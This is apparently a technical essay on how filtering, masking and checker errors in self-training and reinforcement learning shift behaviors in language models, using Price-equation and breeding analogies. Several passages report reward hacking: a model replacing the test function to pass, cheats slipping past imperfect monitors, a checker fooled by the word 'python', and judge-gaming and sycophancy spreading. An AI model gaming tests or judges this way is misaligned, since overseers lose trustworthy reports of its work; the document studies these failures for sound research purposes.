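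With masking, nothing discourages excessive length. *UloRL* (2025) reports that masking made outputs grow rapidly, so its developers scored unfinished answers as wrong. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the more unfinished answers they masked, the faster length grew. When they masked all of them, performance peaked quickly and then declined rapidly. They got better final results by masking only a random fraction of the unfinished answers, and only those that did not end in repetition.

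*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that overlong traces often came from a coding agent stuck in a loop. Discarding these traces removes the examples that would teach the model not to loop, so looping can become more frequent. Something similar happened with Composer's broken calls.

Different length limits explain part of the apparent conflict between these findings. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking unfinished answers helped in earlier stages of training, with shorter limits, but that penalizing them worked better in the last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, reports clear benefits from masking at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but longer answers at 20,000. A tight limit probably cuts short a lot of good reasoning, while more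 of the answers still unfinished at a generous limit are probably loops, which should count as failures.

Masking can also be partial. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes leaving unfinished attempts out of the weight update but still counting their rewards in the group average used to score the other attempts. Including them keeps that average from being too high. Cursor's team saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests and did not use it for Composer 2.

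### Whose fault it was

Dropping a session after a server crash seems fair if the model didn't cause the crash, but a model that runs its own code can cause one. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and separated the two cases. They scored an attempt 0 if the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory. If the server flagged the fault as server-side, for example because another session had exhausted the memory, they dropped the attempt before calculating the group average.

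The rule depends on the server correctly identifying whether it or the agent caused a crash. Each time the server attributes an agent's crash to itself, a failure is left out of the log and the agent's behavior looks better than it is. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and know of no way to make the attribution exact.

Reliable infrastructure matters a great deal, whether broken sessions are recorded as failures or lost. Before Pu and colleagues stabilized their servers, similar runs stalled at about 47% of tasks, while comparable training methods later reached 73% to 74%. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from fewer false failures and how much from fewer lost attempts. KAT-Coder's developers cut the rate of faulty sandbox feedback from roughly 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

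Some systems drop traces for reasons that clearly depend on the model's behavior. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes discarding attempts cut short when the software retries after a malformed tool call, as well as whole tasks with many such retries. These rules resemble the one that Cursor had to abandon, although the paper reports no similar exploitation. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a system that lets the model retry code that can't be parsed but keeps errors that occur when the code runs, because those error messages are genuine feedback. The system also replaces failed attempts that exceed a million tokens, up to three per group. If it replaced all of them, every remaining attempt of that length would be a success, even if such attempts rarely succeeded. These measures apply only during training, and the final tests are run without retries or replacements, so they would reveal any resulting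 damage.

### Screening compared with penalties

In late 2025, researchers compared dropping traces with penalizing them. They trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with GRPO and left a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Before this training, the model almost never did this. After training without countermeasures, about 79% of its answers passed only the model's own version of the tests. In another 14%, the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

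The researchers then added a monitor that flagged cheating. Flagged answers either had no influence on training (screening) or received a penalty. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed near 0% with penalties but reached 0.9% with screening, even though screening removed every successful cheat. Screening had left in answers that tried to replace the tests without counting as full cheats, and those attempts became more common. Replacing the tests was a companion behavior that only the penalty discouraged.

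Imperfect monitors widened the gap between screening and penalties. Cheating exceeded 20% of answers in four screening runs but only one penalty run. With a judge model that was right only about half the time, two of three screening runs ended in cheating, while penalties still gave some protection. In one run, the monitor eventually screened out more than half of the answers, so the cheats it missed made up a larger share of the remaining answers.

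At the same monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3% more problems than penalized models, probably because mistaken penalties discourage good code. Each condition had only three runs, so the count of four against one is only suggestive. The experiment also doesn't show that screening is worse in filtered self-training, where rejected traces have no negative weight.

### Recovering the missing sessions

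The most basic remedy is to create a record when a session starts and add to it as the session proceeds. In the four-pipeline example, the developer would then know that A had 100 sessions, not just the 60 that were logged, and could calculate its logging rate. This works only if a partial trace shows which behavior occurred. If users leave before the assistant has decided whether to run the tests, their sessions belong to neither A nor B, and counting them under B would make B look worse than it is. For users who have opted out, the developer may be able to count sessions but not examine what the model did.

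A record of starts doesn't include the outcomes of abandoned sessions, so the developer has to assign them a value. Let s be the fraction of abandoned sessions that succeeded. A succeeds in 50 + 40s sessions out of 100 and B in 60 + 10s, and the two are equal when s is one third. Without any assumption about s, A's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90% and B's from 60% to 70%, so the developer can't tell from the sessions alone which is better.

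The developer could narrow this down by asking a random sample of users why they left, or by checking whether the assistant's code was still in the project a day later. Using one value of s for both behaviors also assumes that users abandon sessions for the same reasons under each. That may well be false if A's users leave out of impatience and B's leave because they already have their answer.

Reweighting instead counts each logged trace as 1/ℓ traces, so that it also represents similar traces that were not logged. Survey statisticians do the same when some groups answer less often than others. In the example, each logged A trace counts as 1.67 and each logged B trace as 1.11. The accepted A traces then have a total weight of 83 and the accepted B traces 67, which gives A a share of 55.6%, as in the third pipeline.

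Reweighting gives the right answer if a server fault wiped out the missing sessions, because they would then have turned out like the rest, but not if users left because A was failing. It assumes that missing and logged sessions with the same recorded characteristics succeed equally often. Estimating logging rates separately by task type and subscription plan makes this assumption more reasonable, but no such breakdown can verify it.

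Reweighting also requires some logged traces from every group. If the logging rate is 2%, each logged trace counts 50 times, and a handful of unusual sessions can dominate the training set. The rate for GitHub's business customers is zero, so reweighting cannot correct for their missing sessions. The developer would have to assume that individual users' sessions resemble theirs.

If a developer still doesn't know why sessions are missing, they can train one model without those sessions and another with all of them scored as failures, and compare the results. Pu and colleagues say their own system needs this test, but they did not run it and kept no count of the attempts they dropped.

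## What happens over many rounds

Suppose the developer repeats the round many times, with complete logging and training that copies the accepted shares exactly. If the acceptance rates never change, the behavior with the highest acceptance rate eventually takes over. Other behaviors may spread for a while first, because a behavior's share grows whenever its acceptance rate is above the average, and the average may start low.

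Take the three testing habits from earlier, with the same acceptance rates, but start from a model that rarely runs the full suite:

| Rounds completed | Full suite (60% accepted) | Single test (45%) | No tests (30%) | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 39.5% | 29.3% | 45.3% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 27.4% | 4.0% | 54.7% |
| 15 | 94.9% | 5.1% | under 0.1% | 59.2% |

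The share of traces that run a single test nearly doubles in four rounds and then declines. Users still accept these traces 45% of the time, but the average acceptance rate has by then risen above that.

Selection also weakens as variety disappears. The average acceptance rate rises by Var(a)/ā each round, which is 2.0 points in the first round, 3.0 in the fifth and only 0.2 in the sixteenth. The rate may therefore plateau because the model has no alternative left that users accept more often, even if users still don't have what they want.

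### Picking one output out of several

Many products show users several outputs and let them pick a favorite. The image generator Midjourney offers four images per request, and a public training dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect of repeatedly training a model on such picks.

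In their model, the user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to its appeal, v. (They write v as e^r, where r is a reward.) If the next model copies the distribution of picks exactly, the probability of output x changes from round t to round t + 1 by

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

where H(x) is the average of K·v(x) / (v(x) + the total appeal of the K − 1 competing outputs). That is the probability that the user picks x, divided by the average probability of 1/K. H is therefore the relative acceptance rate, w, from the Price equation. It can't exceed K, so picking from four images can at most quadruple an image's probability in one round.

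A small K also weakens selection. Suppose replies with a test run have an appeal of 3 and other replies have an appeal of 2, the familiar ratio of 1.5, and test-running starts at 20%. Picking from two replies raises it to 23.2%, picking from four to 25.1%, and picking from a very large number to 27.3%. With only two replies, both are often of the same kind, in which case the user's preference has no effect.

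Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal rises every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(v)/v_max

where v_max is the highest appeal among the outputs that the initial model can produce. This resembles the Var(a)/ā rule, with the maximum in place of the average because the result is a lower bound. In the example with two replies, the bound is 0.027 and the actual rise is 0.032.

Average appeal keeps rising until it reaches v_max and the variance reaches zero. The final model produces only the initial model's most appealing outputs, in the same proportions to each other as in the initial model. For example, if two kinds of reply tie for the highest appeal and the initial model wrote them in a ratio of three to one, the final model does too. An output that the initial model never produces does not appear in the final model, even if users would have loved it.

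When K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as a single run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the initial model. More rounds therefore correspond to a weaker penalty, which lets the model move further from where it started.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 images, simulated users kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the simulated users favored images that a classifier recognized as airplanes, airplanes took over within ten rounds. In another run, they favored images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class, but the classes still became more and more unequal. This happened because the classifier's confidence depends partly on the class, which makes class a companion of confidence in the same way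 that the checklist was a companion of test-running.

Making real photographs two thirds of the training data kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling off. In theory, when users pick from K options, the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter when K is four. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that within this limit the model also settles on one distribution, whatever its starting point. For a finite K and a larger fraction of picks, the paper leaves open whether the model settles at all.

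### When users disagree

Zhao and colleagues also consider users with different tastes. When users pick from many outputs, the kind with the highest average appeal takes over, even if most users prefer another kind. Suppose brief replies have an appeal of 2 to everyone, while long explanations have an appeal of 15 to 10% of users and 1 to the rest. Long explanations average 2.4, so they take over even though 90% of users prefer brief replies.

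The rise of long explanations to 100% of replies depends on drawing a separate taste for each output, as if a different user had scored every reply. If one person compares all the replies, a user who likes long explanations still picks only one reply per request, however strong that preference is. With the same tastes, long explanations then settle at about 6% of replies.

The update rule for two consistent groups shows why. Let φ be the fraction of picks that come from the second group, and let u be an output's appeal to that group. For large K,

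p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ)·v(x)/v̄ + φ·u(x)/ū]

An explanation's appeal to each group is divided by that group's average. When long explanations are rare, the enthusiasts' average is low, so the few long ones get a large boost. Long explanations grow by 16% in a round when their share is 1%, but shrink by 22% when it is 50%.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, asked what a second group does to the first group's satisfaction. For large K, the Price equation with v as the trait gives the answer:

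Δv̄ = (1 − φ)·Var(v)/v̄ + φ·Cov(v, u)/ū

Wei and Zhang prove bounds with these same two terms for any K. The variance term is never negative. The covariance term is positive if the two groups tend to like the same outputs, and the second group then helps the first. If the covariance is negative, the second group reduces the first group's gains, and average appeal to the first group falls when the covariance term outweighs the variance term. When real data is mixed in and the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer prove that the first group ends up better off than with the real data alone, but they don't prove that it ends up worse off either.

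The covariance depends on what the model currently produces, so it can change sign. For example, suppose two groups of programmers both want working code, but one wants long comments and the other wants none. While much of the code is broken, the groups mostly agree on what to accept. Once nearly all of it works, they select mainly on the comments, which they disagree about.

Disagreement can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that if two groups' preferences differ enough, the model keeps producing what each group wants, in proportions close to each group's share of the picks, even without real data. The long explanations settled at 6% rather than 10% because each group still sometimes picks the other's favorite.

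Their image experiments support this only for fairly even splits. They measured variety by the entropy of the CIFAR-10 classes, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.3 if all ten are equally common. The entropy ended at 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two equal groups and 1.69 with five. But with a 30–70 split, it was only 0.04. Two classes in those proportions would have given 0.61, so the minority's class must have almost vanished.

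### Acceptance that depends on the share

The enthusiasts' boost shrank as long explanations spread. The same can happen with a single group of users if they tire of a habit. Suppose they accept 40% of replies without a test run, and that their acceptance of replies with one falls as test runs become more common:

a₁ = 0.60 − 0.40p, a₀ = 0.40

The two rates are equal at p = 0.5. Test-running grows below that point and shrinks above it, so its share settles at 50%. Starting from 20%, the share reaches 39.6% after five rounds, compared with 65.5% when the rates stayed at 60% and 40%. Near 50%, each round closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap.

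The average acceptance rate falls from 42.4% to 40%, the rate it would have if the assistant never ran tests. Jäger's prisoner's dilemma showed the same kind of decline.

Familiarity can have the opposite effect. Programmers may accept a reply more readily once they know its format and can check it quickly. Let a₁ = 0.30 + 0.40p and keep a₀ at 0.40. The rates are equal at p = 0.25, which is now a threshold. A model that starts at 20% loses the habit, while one that starts at 30% ends up running the tests every time.

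In the long run, users accept 40% of replies in the first case and 70% in the second. The loop can therefore settle on the outcome that users like less, and more rounds won't change that. A single batch of demonstrations that raised the share from 20% to 30% would change the result permanently.

### Approval up, engagement down

A reward model can rate a new version's replies higher even as users' engagement falls, as happened with version 12 of Meta's chat-character model. Nie and colleagues compared each new version with its predecessor by how often a reward model rated the new version's replies higher and by a week-long test on real users. On prompts from user traffic, version 12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, whereas successful versions won between 50% and 65%. In the user test, engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) rose by 0.05%, and engagement depth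 (how much active users did with it) fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Results on prompts from Meta's internal testers had already pointed to a problem, since the reward model preferred version 12 in only 43.7% of those comparisons. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap in preference rate between the two sets of prompts as a warning sign and aim for a rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling, and engagement gains returned. Because this is one failure out of eight deployed versions, the exact ceiling is a rule of thumb, but the case shows that a record approval score can be a sign of a problem.

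### Chance

The analysis so far assumes that each behavior's share follows its expected path. But a real training set is a finite sample, so for rare behaviors the sampling error can be larger than the selection differential.

Suppose 5% of traces show a behavior, users accept 44% of those and 40% of the rest, and the developer trains on 200 accepted traces. The average acceptance rate is 40.2%, so S is 0.05 × (0.44 − 0.402)/0.402, or about 0.005. The standard sampling error of a share near 5% among 200 traces is

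√(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.015

which is about three times as large. In roughly a third of such rounds, the behavior's share would fall even though users prefer it. The training set would need a little over 2,000 traces for the error to be as small as S.

Selection gains ground over time because it pushes in the same direction every round, while chance pushes both ways. After t rounds, the expected shift is about 0.005t and the accumulated error about 0.015√t, so the two are equal after nine rounds. The behavior has to survive that long, though. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* gives the probability that a sample of M items contains no example of something with share p:

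(1 − p)^M

With 200 accepted traces and no selection, a behavior at 1% has a 13% chance of being absent from all of them, and one at 0.1% has an 82% chance. In the paper's word-counting model, a word that drops to zero never comes back. A word's expected share stays constant, so a word that starts at 5% eventually replaces its rivals in 5% of chains and disappears in the other 95%. Keeping half of the old text in each generation cuts the variance each round adds to a quarter.

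Neural networks forget less abruptly. Fine-tuning on 200 traces that lack a behavior makes it rarer, but seldom impossible. If the behavior's share really is zero, though, selection can't bring it back.

A developer can introduce a new habit with demonstrations, a new tool or a different system prompt. Training can also produce one by combining habits the model already has, and the new habit then first appears in the transmission term. The longer plans in later Blocksworld generations are a likely example. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues rules out new habits of this kind only because it assumes exact copying.

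It is also hard to tell an absent habit from a very rare one. A habit that appears once in 100,000 traces has a 1% chance of turning up in a test of 1,000 traces, but a million product sessions will contain about ten examples that the filter could select.

### Filters that make mistakes

Filters make errors too, and these can either slow learning down or reverse it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied which of the two happens under GRPO. They grouped a model's answers into recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and found that the approaches' shares follow an equation much like the replicator equation. Its direction depends on

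J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the fraction of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. J is the first rate minus the second. Over many rounds, correct answers become more common if J is positive, and the model unlearns them if J is negative. If J is zero, the shares of correct and wrong answers change only by chance.

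This boundary is already known for filtered self-training. If the behavior is "gives a correct answer", a₁ is the true-positive rate and a₀ is the false-positive rate, so J = a₁ − a₀, which has the same sign as S.

Rad and colleagues tested the boundary by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. The base model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first try. The table gives averages over five runs:

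| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where they had predicted. Their title refers to a stronger prediction, that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy and errors affect only how fast training reaches it. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the accuracies were still far apart when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

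The two rows with J = 0.3 would differ far more in filtered self-training. A filter that rejects 70% of correct answers but accepts no wrong ones leaves a small training set in which every answer is correct. One that accepts every correct answer and 70% of the wrong ones raises the share of correct answers only from 12.8% to 17.3%. GRPO narrows this difference by comparing each answer with its group's average.

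Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that random errors mostly just slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math test with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so a positive J does not rule out collapse.

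Checker errors that a model can trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. The replicator equation explains both results because a trigger's spread depends on its own acceptance rate, whereas J averages over all wrong answers.

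That average can be misleading. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the filter accepts 90% of them. Another 2% of answers use a trick that always passes, and the filter accepts 1% of the remaining wrong answers. J starts high, at 0.85. With exact copying, accuracy rises to 95% in two rounds. By then nearly every wrong answer left uses the trick, so J has dropped to about −0.10. The ratio of trick answers to correct answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, and trick answers outnumber correct ones in round 31.

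If the filter had accepted every correct answer, the trick would have had no advantage over them. That may have happened in an experiment with a real set of inadequate tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with GRPO on 250 problems that have about three tests each, and trained others on the same problems with about a hundred different tests each. The share of wrong programs that passed the weak tests stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. The untrained models had already written the same wrong programs, so training preserved an existing error instead of teaching a new one. In the main model family, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but lowered performance on new problems by only 0.2 points. These runs lasted 400 steps, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't rule out growth in larger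 models or longer training.

### Why rare behaviors start slowly

Exact copying is a good approximation only if training continues until the model matches the accepted traces. GRPO and similar methods take a few small steps and then collect new traces, so rare behaviors spread more slowly than they would under exact copying.

In the simplest description, a single adjustable number z controls the share, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the accepted traces' average log-probability with respect to z is p′ − p, which is S. A small training step of size η therefore changes z by η·S. But the share itself changes by only p(1 − p) per unit of z, so

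Δp ≈ η · p(1 − p) · S = η · [p(1 − p)]² · (a₁ − a₀)/ā

S contains one factor of p(1 − p), and converting z to p adds a second. Retention, h, is therefore η·p(1 − p), which changes with the share p. With η = 1, a behavior at 50% moves a quarter as fast as under exact copying, and one at 1% moves about a hundredth as fast. If the relative gap in acceptance rates stays constant, the climb from 1% to 50% takes about 24 times as long as under exact copying.

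Rad and colleagues find the same squared factor in GRPO, although GRPO partly offsets it by dividing by the spread of the rewards. With a perfect checker and 1% of answers correct, the slowdown is about 10-fold instead of 100-fold. They also show that limiting how much each training step changes the output probabilities, rather than z, removes the extra factor and restores the ordinary replicator equation.

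The extra factor also produces a version of the rich-get-richer effect in Geodesic's toy model. Under the GRPO equation, the most common correct approach grows fastest and eventually displaces the other correct ones. Real networks don't have a separate z for each behavior, so training on a common habit may also strengthen a rare one that resembles it. Otherwise, the rare habit has to appear in the sample before training can reinforce it, and a habit that occurs in 1% of attempts is missing from 92% of groups of eight.

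## Measuring the terms and forecasting the next model

The 7.3 points of selection for test-running came from invented acceptance rates. To get a real figure, a developer has to label traces from before and after filtering. Retention (h) and training bias (b) are harder to measure because their effects appear only after retraining, and always together.

### Labeling a behavior

The written definition of a trait such as "runs the tests before replying" should cover ambiguous traces, such as those in which the tests crashed halfway or the assistant ran them and then edited the code again. The developer should write it before finding out which traces passed the filter, since it is easy to be generous to the accepted ones. Two people can then label the same hundred traces, and if they often disagree, the definition needs more work.

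A judge model can do most of the labeling, but it should not be the model that does the filtering. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system whose judge-assigned score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system found wording that the judge rewarded. A developer who used the same judge to label the answers would have recorded the rise as a real improvement.

The developer then labels a random sample of all traces, including rejected ones and as many unlogged ones as possible, and a random sample of accepted traces. If 27.3% of 1,000 independent accepted traces contain a test run, the standard error of that share is

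√(0.273 × 0.727/1,000) ≈ 0.014

The share among all traces, estimated from another 1,000 labels, has a standard error of 0.013. S is the difference between the two shares, so its standard error is about 0.019, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 11 percentage points.

Labeling one random sample of 1,000 traces and noting which of them passed gives an error in S of about 0.015 with half the labels. Both shares come from the same traces, so a chance excess of test runs tends to raise both and partly cancels out. This works badly with a strict filter, because if only 5% of traces pass, the sample contains about 50 accepted ones and the error grows to about 0.06.

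These standard errors are too small if many sessions come from the same users. Suppose the 1,000 accepted traces are ten sessions from each of 100 users, and the correlation between two sessions of one user is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error of the accepted share is 0.027 instead of 0.014.

### Labeling errors

An imperfect labeler usually makes S look smaller. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that it multiplies the difference between two shares by J, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Suppose a labeler detects test runs in 90% of the traces that contain them and wrongly reports them in 15% of the traces that don't, so J is 0.75. It will report test runs in 30% of all traces and 35.5% of accepted ones, and the developer will calculate an S of 5.5 points instead of 7.3.

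To correct a measured share, one subtracts the false-positive rate and divides the result by J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides such a correction with confidence intervals. Dividing by J also increases the sampling error, in this case by a third.

If the labeler makes the same errors on the old and new models' traces, Δp shrinks by the same factor as S. Because h is a ratio of two such differences, an estimate of it then needs no correction, but an estimate of b does.

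Labeling errors are more serious when they differ between groups of traces. Suppose accepted traces are tidier, so the labeler finds 90% of the test runs in them but only 80% of those in traces generally. If the true share of test runs is 20% in both groups, S will appear to be 2 points when it is actually zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a comparison of two models in which such a difference made several correction methods favor the wrong model with high confidence. The developer should therefore check the labeler against human labels separately for all traces, accepted traces and the new model's traces.

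Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a labeler for a rare behavior. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of responses broke a rule. One judge model caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second was more accurate (90% against 85%), but its J was lower (0.49 against 0.61), so it would have shrunk a real difference more.

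### A measured selection differential

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what amounts to S for a real model, although they were studying evaluation and did no retraining. The behavior was whether a model changed its answer appropriately after an edit to the arithmetic it was reasoning through. The filter kept only the problems whose original version the model had solved. They calculated

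Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the model responded appropriately and C is 1 if its original answer was correct. This is the selection term of the Price equation for a yes/no behavior. In 1,000 traces from the language model GLM-5.3, it came to +7.4 points, and it was also positive in the other three deployments they tested.

Pan and Pan then grouped the problems by the number of editable operations. Differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.2 points. The other 4.2 points are not necessarily an effect of the behavior, because problems with the same number of operations can still differ in difficulty.

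### Retraining with a control

After retraining, the developer measures the share again by giving the old and new models the same prompts, none of which appear in either training set. The prompts should resemble real requests, and the system prompt, tools and sampling settings should match deployment. Production traffic alone can mislead. For example, mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in March 2026, but OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the "Nerdy" personality, not to a change in the model's training.

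Suppose the old assistant runs the tests on 20.0% of the held-out prompts and the new one on 22.6%. If S is 7.3 points, the rise of 2.6 points fits two explanations equally well: a retention of 0.36 with no training bias, or a retention of 1 with a bias of −4.7 points. If S later falls to 3 points, test-running will keep spreading under the first explanation but decline under the second.

To tell them apart, the developer needs the control trained on randomly chosen traces, with the same starting weights, settings and amount of data as the new model. If this control runs the tests on 19.0% of the prompts, b is −1.0 point. The difference between the new model and the control, 3.6 points, is h·S, so h is about 0.49. This estimate is still very rough, with a standard error of about 0.28 if each share is based on 1,000 independent labels. Reducing the error below 0.1 takes around 10,000 labels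 per share.

In theory, a control that continues from the current model should barely move at first. Fine-tuning follows the average of ∇ log π(y) over the training traces, and for random samples from the model itself that average is

Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1 whatever the weights are. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) gives this proof and points out that the result can fail if training weights answers by length or omits part of what the model sampled. If the control does drift, these are good places to look for the cause, along with mixed-in data, a restart from the base model, and the later steps of training, when the model no longer matches its samples.

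Breeders keep unselected control lines for much the same reason. In *Fitness consequences of artificial selection on relative male genital size*, an experiment with male fish, random environmental effects changed body size in every generation, so the researchers measured each selected line by its deviation from the control line. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* applies the method to ten generations of plants. It plots the difference between selected and control plants against the cumulative selection differential and estimates heritability as the slope.

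The developer of a retrained model can plot Δp against S, with one point per round. The slope estimates h and the intercept estimates b, if both stay roughly constant. If every round has nearly the same S, the points don't determine a slope. In that case, the developer can train several models from the same start on different selections, including one that favors traces without the behavior.

Measurement noise in S flattens the slope. If the true S varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 3 points and each measurement has a standard error of 1.9 points, a true retention of 0.5 will appear as about 0.36. Using the same estimate of p to calculate both S and Δp tends to steepen the slope, because an estimate that is too high by chance lowers both and makes them appear related. Estimating p from a separate sample for each avoids this second error.

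The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds. Roe and colleagues reran a case in which sycophancy had grown. Sycophancy grew again in five of the ten reruns that kept the same first trained model, but in none of the reruns that retrained that model as well.

### Forecasts from spread and agreement

A five-week project from July 2026 is the most direct test so far of whether such measurements can forecast filtered self-training. Its author fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have one of two traits. The first was risk-seeking, measured as the share of answers that chose a risky gamble. The second was a tendency to produce insecure code, measured by asking the model three questions about its own coding habits and having the untrained base model score how insecure the answers were, from 0 to 1.

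In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt. A judge compared each with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The author then measured the trait again on held-out prompts. The author also varied the judge and the sources of the candidates and alternatives.

The project forecasts S, the trait's mean among the kept answers minus its mean among all six, as

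S ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among a prompt's six candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Both are averages over the round's prompts. If the spread is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score 0.2 higher on the trait than the whole pool. If all the candidates score the same on the trait, or if the judge's preferences are uncorrelated with it, S is zero.

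Breeders use a similar product with a third factor, intensity. In his lecture notes *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, Walsh (2016) writes the response to selection as intensity × accuracy × the square root of the usable variance. Intensity is how far above average the selected animals are, in standard deviations. Keeping the top 5% gives an intensity of 2.06. Keeping the best two of six gives about 0.95 if the scores follow a bell curve. That is close to 1, which is probably why the project could leave this factor out. With a much stricter filter, spread times agreement alone would underestimate S.

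Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in the actual S (an R² of 0.80). This is partly a check on arithmetic, since the agreement came from the same round's judge scores. The real forecasts are in the table, which gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Forecast | Error | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Next value equals the mean of the kept answers (340 rounds) | 0.081 | 0.128 |
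| One round ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Four rounds ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| Final value of the run, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The rule in the top row sets h to 1 and b to zero without fitting anything to the data. It beats a forecast of no change by about a third, so training carried most of the selection forward in these runs. But the project did not estimate h and b separately, and a bias that varied between conditions could explain some of the remaining error.

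The forecasts for whole runs are more impressive. They apply the one-round rule repeatedly, using the spread and agreement from the first round, and their errors grow only slowly. A forecast of no change does badly over a whole run because the traits moved mostly in the first few rounds.

The author also added noise to the trait measurement, the judge's choice and the training. The simulated runs then resembled the real ones. They changed direction an average of 1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20 for the real runs, and their final values had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370. The bands meant to contain 80% of the real final values contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

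Much of the remaining error arose because the judge's agreement drifted. Training keeps changing the pool, and a judge that favors cautious answers in one pool may select on something else in the next. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, this drift sent some runs up and others down, and no forecast that holds agreement fixed could have predicted the split. The models were also small, the runs were short, and the insecure-code measure recorded what a model wrote about its habits instead of the code it produced.

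Walsh lists similar conditions for forecasts over several generations: a reliable heritability, no change in the environment, and no genetic change that would alter the heritability. Breeding forecasts can still fail. Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020) bred one line of medaka fish for large size and another for small size over six generations, with a control line, in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*. The large line grew, but the small line stayed the same size as the control. Chance and errors in the genetic estimates couldn't explain the mismatch.

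A stricter filter can reverse the direction of selection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for reinforcement learning from a learned reward. Suppose flattering replies usually score below average, but a few get the highest scores. A filter that keeps the top half of replies will select against flattery, while one that keeps the top 1% may select for it. Results from the lenient filter would then predict the wrong direction for the strict one.

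### Evidence from other training runs

The closest thing to a replication uses reinforcement learning instead of filtered self-training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, a wrong hint had almost no effect after training.

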